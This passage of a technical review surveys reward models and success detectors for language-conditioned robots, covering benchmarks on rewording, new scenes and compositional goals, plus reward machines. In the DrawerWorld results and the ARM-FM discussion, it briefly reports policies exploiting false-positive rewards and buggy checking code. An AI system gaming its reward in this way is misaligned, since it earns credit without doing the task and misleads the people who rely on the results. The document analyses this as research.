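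RoboReward's models take a video of a whole attempt and score its progress from 1 to 5. On 2,831 examples that people had checked, the larger model was off by 0.67 points on average. The pretrained model it was built from was off by 0.89, and the best general-purpose model, GPT-5 mini, was off by 0.69.

Most of the original training videos showed successes, so the researchers created failures by keeping the video and changing the instruction. For example, they could pair a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot with an instruction to clean the pot. They also cut some successful videos short. When they trained the smaller model without either kind of failure, its average error rose from 0.85 to 1.45, worse than its pretrained base's 1.03. IMAGINE gets its negative examples from the goals its partner leaves out, and a pretrained model evidently needs negative examples too.

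In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing pretraining itself. They trained a vision-language model, which processes images and text, on more than a million videos of robots and people. It learned to predict progress and success, and to pick the better of two attempts. They then tested it on 976 new videos from scenes outside the training data. Their ranking score is 1 if the rewards always put failed, partly successful and successful attempts in the right order, and about 0 if the order is random.

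Robometer scored 0.64, but the score fell to 0.01 when Liang and colleagues replaced its pretrained model with a scaled-up version of ReWiND's network. This comparison doesn't isolate pretraining, because the replacement was also smaller and had a different design, and ReWiND normally uses pretrained encoders of its own. Still, the large drop suggests that broad training on images and text together helps a model judge new tasks.

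Many studies of reward models also report how steadily the reward rises during successful attempts. This is a weak test, because a model that always predicts steady progress would do well whatever the instruction was. A version of Robometer trained without comparing attempts had a correlation of 0.93 between reward and time in the new scenes, almost the same as the full model's 0.94, but this version's ranking score was only 0.31.

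### New wording for the same goal

Zhang and colleagues wrote three extra instructions for each of 17 simulated tasks that their reward model hadn't trained on. The rank correlation between reward and time averaged 0.74 across the different wordings. It fell to 0.52 when they trained the reward model without the reworded instructions that a language model had generated. The pretrained text encoder alone was therefore not enough to make the rewards robust to rewording.

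Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, tested rewording on a larger scale, using 2,390 robot videos and about nine rewordings of each video's task, such as "Pick radish, then place in pink bowl" and "After picking radish, place in pink bowl". They counted scores of 1 or 2 as failure and 4 or 5 as success. The table shows the share of videos that a model scored as a failure under one wording and a success under another.

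| Model | Synonyms | New sentence structure | Action reworded as a result, or the reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 48% | 56% | 61% |
| GPT-5.1 | 15% | 20% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5% | 14% | 16% |
| RoboReward 8B | 3% | 10% | 11% |

These percentages are high partly because one contradiction among about nine wordings is enough to count. The last column shows how often a single rewording reversed the original verdict, which was about 10 per cent of the time for GPT-5.1 and about 4 per cent for RoboReward. Consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a model that rejected every video would never contradict itself. RoboReward also had the lowest average error, but the benchmark takes its videos from RoboReward's own test set, which gives that model an advantage.

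Among models with similar average errors, those that contradicted themselves more often also chose worse attempts when picking the best from a set. Larger models were not reliably more stable. All these general-purpose models predate the strongest ones of late 2026, which may do better.

*D&A* (2026) combines new scenes with ten rewordings for each of 14 tasks. Prompting a strong vision-language model worked far better on this test than two specialised ways of extracting rewards from pretrained models. Describing each video and assessing it in separate steps improved the results further. The test has only 54 videos, so these results are a rough indication at best.

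### New objects and new combinations

RoboReward used its larger reward model to train a real robot arm on two tasks that were not in the model's training data. Success at moving a toy monkey onto a towel rose from 5 to 50 per cent, and success at opening a drawer rose from 10 to 80 per cent. With rewards from a person, the robot reached 75 per cent on the toy task and 90 per cent on the drawer task. The reward model was useful on both new tasks, but clearly less reliable than a person on the toy task.

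Liang and colleagues found that RoboReward often gave the maximum score for the wrong task, such as picking up the wrong object. In one of their experiments, these false positives ended attempts early and reinforced the mistake. The robot's success rate rose from 20 to 55 per cent with RoboReward and to 85 per cent with Robometer. Robometer's training includes videos paired with instructions for other tasks, labelled as zero progress.

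ReWiND and Robometer were also tested by pairing every video in a set with every instruction. Correct pairs should get high rewards and mismatched pairs low ones, and both models separated them better than the alternatives did. But many mismatches are easy to detect. For example, a model can score a video of a door low for an instruction about a button without identifying what happened in the video. A stricter test would keep the same objects and change only the action or the relation between them.

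One version of ReWiND comes fairly close to a controlled test of new combinations. Its reward model was trained on 20 simulated tasks, with no other robot data, and tested on 17 others, such as closing a door after training on opening one. It scored 0.76, on a scale from −1 to 1, for ranking failed, nearly successful and successful attempts. Adding 356,000 videos from other robots raised the score to 0.82, but the videos' roughly 59,000 different instructions may have included some of the test tasks. Even without those videos, the model used pretrained encoders, and the researchers didn't hold out particular pairs of words as Colas and colleagues did.

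On a real robot, Zhang and colleagues trained policies on five tasks, including putting an orange cup on a red plate and putting "the fruit-colored object" in a box. An hour of training raised the average success rate from 12 to 68 per cent. However, a person still had to signal when the robot succeeded. Zhang and colleagues say they couldn't use a fixed reward threshold because the range of rewards varies between unseen tasks. ReWiND can therefore guide a policy towards a new goal, but it can't replace a goal-achievement classifier.

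Indirect evidence also suggests that pretrained models need extra training to judge colours, relations and numbers. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) used several reward models to train an image generator, then scored its pictures on 300 prompts for each property. The best average came from a reward model trained on examples that targeted these properties. Without those examples, the same kind of reward model led to worse pictures in all three categories. The prompts were a random sample rather than held-out combinations, and the scores measure the generator's pictures rather than the reward model's own judgements.

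Liu, Yang and Lei (2026), in *One Word, Different Action*, controlled the combinations more carefully. Language models had to choose objects for a robot to inspect, following instructions that combined requirements such as excluding one object and choosing exactly two. The models were also tested on each requirement separately in the same scene. Three of the four models sometimes failed a combined instruction even though they got each requirement right separately. The fourth, Qwen2.5-7B, made no such mistakes.

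All four models were better at keeping the same answer when only the wording changed than at changing it when the meaning changed. A reward model with this weakness would reward outcomes that almost meet the goal. But these models chose actions from text rather than judging outcomes, and three of the four were small. The test controls which requirements appear together, but the combinations may still have appeared in pretraining.

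### New scenes and robots

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 success detectors on 2,197 robot attempts from 14 sources. It reports balanced accuracy, the average of a detector's accuracy on successes and on failures, so random guessing scores 0.50. The best detector, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77. RoboReward's larger model had come first on RoboReward's own benchmark, but on FailBench it scored 0.62, while a general-purpose model of the same size scored 0.69.

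One possible reason is that many of RoboReward's training failures were artificial, made by changing instructions or cutting videos short. Three quarters of FailBench's failures, such as a part stopping just short of its slot, happened naturally. Training on artificial failures may teach a model to recognise how researchers made them. All five specialised detectors did worse than the pretrained models they were built from, which suggests that specialised training can make a model less reliable on data unlike its training data.

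Detectors did well when the movement of an object revealed the outcome, but none scored above 0.60 on assembly tasks where success depended on contact between parts. The main difficulty in these tasks is seeing what happened, regardless of how the goal is worded. Playground avoids this difficulty by giving the classifier exact features.

When the video was ambiguous, the detectors tended to predict success, and longer reasoning didn't correct this. Such errors are false positives, which would probably be more harmful than false negatives if the detectors' outputs were used as rewards. Cropping the video to the part that showed the outcome raised the best detector's accuracy by about two percentage points.

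### Combining learned concepts by fixed rules

*Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (Li, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) uses no pretrained model. Its agent learns to recognise basic concepts and combines them by fixed rules, which is close to the design suggested by the theory of compositional generalization. The goals are written in a formal language rather than English.

The agent starts with recorded episodes in which every state is labelled with which propositions are true. In GeoGrid, an eight-by-eight grid with six coloured shapes, five labels record whether the agent is at a red object, a green object, a blue object, a triangle or a circle. A neural network learns to predict these labels.

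A person then writes a task as a reward machine, a set of stages connected by logical conditions. For the task "go to a red triangle, then a green triangle", the machine moves to its second stage when "red" and "triangle" are both true. It gives a reward of 1 when "green" and "triangle" are both true after that. At each step, the agent computes

ω = L(s′)

u′ = δ_u(u, ω)

r = δ_r(u, ω)

Here L is the learned network, s′ the new state and ω the set of propositions that L predicts to be true. The rules δ_u and δ_r use ω and the current stage u to determine the next stage u′ and the reward r. The policy learns from this reward without further labels. Because the stage records what has already happened, a reward machine can also express goals that depend on past events, such as grasping a lion and then letting go.

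Long tasks seldom produce a reward by chance, so the agent also learns from hints about its progress. From the recordings, it learns one value function for each proposition and one for its opposite. Each estimates how quickly and reliably the agent could make that condition true. The agent then combines the estimates:

V(A or B) ≈ max(V(A), V(B))

V(A and B) ≈ min(V(A), V(B))

With five propositions, ten value functions are enough to estimate progress towards any of about 4.3 billion different logical conditions. But the estimates can be wrong. An agent standing between a red circle and a green triangle is close to something red and close to a triangle, so the estimate for "red and triangle" would be too high if there were no red triangle nearby. The error affects only the hints, because the reward machine still requires both propositions to be true at once.

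### Results on unseen tasks

Li and colleagues trained the GeoGrid agent on 5,000 episodes of random actions. In DrawerWorld, a simulated robot environment with two drawers and three boxes, they used 350 episodes they recorded by controlling the robot themselves. For comparison, they trained a network on the same recordings to predict the reward for each whole task directly. This network had an advantage because its training included labels for all the test tasks. They also trained policies to imitate the recordings. The table gives total reward per episode according to the true labels.

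| Task | Best recorded episode | Ground-Compose-Reinforce | Direct reward model | Best imitation policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit a red, a green and a blue triangle in order | 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Repeat that sequence as often as possible | 3 | 5.36 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Visit all objects, red before blue before green | 1 | 0.94 | 0 | 0 |
| Visit a red, a blue and a green object, avoiding triangles | 1 | 1.00 | −0.14 | −0.84 |
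| Hold up the red box as long as possible | 736 | 1,538 | 0 | 0 |
| Find the green box and lift it | 1 | 0.61 | 0 | 0 |

A seventh task, picking up all three boxes in turn, is the clearest controlled test of a new combination. The researchers made sure that no recorded episode involved deliberately handling more than one box. Li and colleagues report that their agent did significantly better than the best recording, which earned no reward. The direct reward model and the imitation policies also earned no reward.

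The direct reward model failed in different ways in the two environments. In GeoGrid, it gave almost no reward to most episodes, probably because its training data included so few successes. In DrawerWorld, the policy trained on it collected high predicted rewards but almost no real ones, so the policy had learned to exploit the model's false positives.

The compositional system did much better, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rules for combining concepts. The reward machine also keeps track of completed stages, while the other networks had to learn what to remember from past observations.

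The choice of propositions also determines how much the system has to generalize. DrawerWorld has a separate proposition for lifting each box, and the training data contains labelled examples for all of them, so the tests don't show whether the network could recognise a fourth box being lifted. In Playground, a network that learned to detect growth in lions would still have to detect it in trees, and the system would need labelled examples of a flower before it could use the word "flower".

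### Having a foundation model write the reward

Pretrained models could help with unfamiliar words. Li and colleagues showed that ChatGPT-4o and o3 could translate English descriptions of rewards into reward machines without special training. Creus Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) built a system around this idea in *ARM-FM*.

ARM-FM gives a foundation model (a large pretrained model) a description of the task and an image of the environment. The foundation model writes the reward machine, along with Python code that checks the machine's conditions and a short instruction for each stage. Another model criticises the result over several rounds, and a person can also correct it. The policy receives the current stage's instruction as a list of numbers, so it can reuse what it has learned from similar instructions.

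This worked on difficult tasks when GPT-4o wrote the rewards. In three grid puzzles with locked doors, keys and obstacles, the ARM-FM agent came close to the maximum reward, while the other agents made no progress. Creus Castanyer and colleagues also trained a policy on two tasks, each with its own reward machine. The policy then completed a third task made of similar steps without further training.

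That result is a single example of zero-shot generalization by the policy. It doesn't test whether a learned classifier can judge an unseen combination, because the foundation model writes new checking code for each task. For a new word such as "flower", the foundation model would only need to write a suitable check, which is easy if the environment gives the program a list of objects but much harder if the program has only a camera image. Ground-Compose-Reinforce can learn its checks from raw observations, but it needs labels for every proposition.

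The code can also be wrong. Creus Castanyer and colleagues had several open models write reward machines for 1,000 tasks, and another language model assessed the results. Larger models got everything right more often. One model was better at designing the stages than at writing the code to check them. A mistake in that code would give the same wrong reward every time the situation came up, so a policy could learn to exploit it. But a person can read and correct the code, unlike the weights of a neural network.

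### Language models as judges for agents that set their own goals

Pretrained models can also help an agent choose its goals. Creus Castanyer and colleagues describe ELLM, in which a language model suggests plausibly useful goals and the agent gets rewards for reaching them. The language model would probably suggest fewer impossible goals than IMAGINE's word-substitution rule, since little in its training data would lead it to propose growing a lamp. They also describe two systems that turn a language model's feedback into rewards. Motif learns a reward from the language model's preferences between episodes, and ONI keeps updating a reward model as new feedback arrives. Preferring one episode to another is a different task from deciding whether the agent has achieved a particular imagined goal.

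An agent that relies on a pretrained judge still needs protection against the judge's mistakes. Zakharov and Whiteson (2025), in *GoalLadder*, reduce their effect by comparing images repeatedly. The agent collects images of states it has reached, and a vision-language model decides which of two images is closer to the goal in the instruction. Each image has a rating like a chess player's. The expected score of image i against image j is

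E_i = 1 / (1 + 10^((e_j − e_i)/C))

where e_i and e_j are their ratings and C controls how much a difference in ratings matters. An image's rating rises when it does better than expected and falls when it does worse. The agent then gets more reward the closer its current state is to the top-rated image, according to a separate network that encodes images.

One wrong comparison therefore has little effect if later comparisons contradict it. Across seven simulated control and robot tasks, GoalLadder averaged about 95 per cent success, against about 45 per cent for the best competing method. But each agent trained on a single instruction, so the experiments don't test held-out goals. The method also requires a goal that a single image can show, which rules out "was grasp".

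Repeated comparisons help only if the judge's errors vary. When the goal is to put a toy on a towel, a vision-language model may consistently rate an image of a robot holding the toy above the towel higher than one of the toy lying on it. More comparisons will then only make the wrong image's higher rating more certain.
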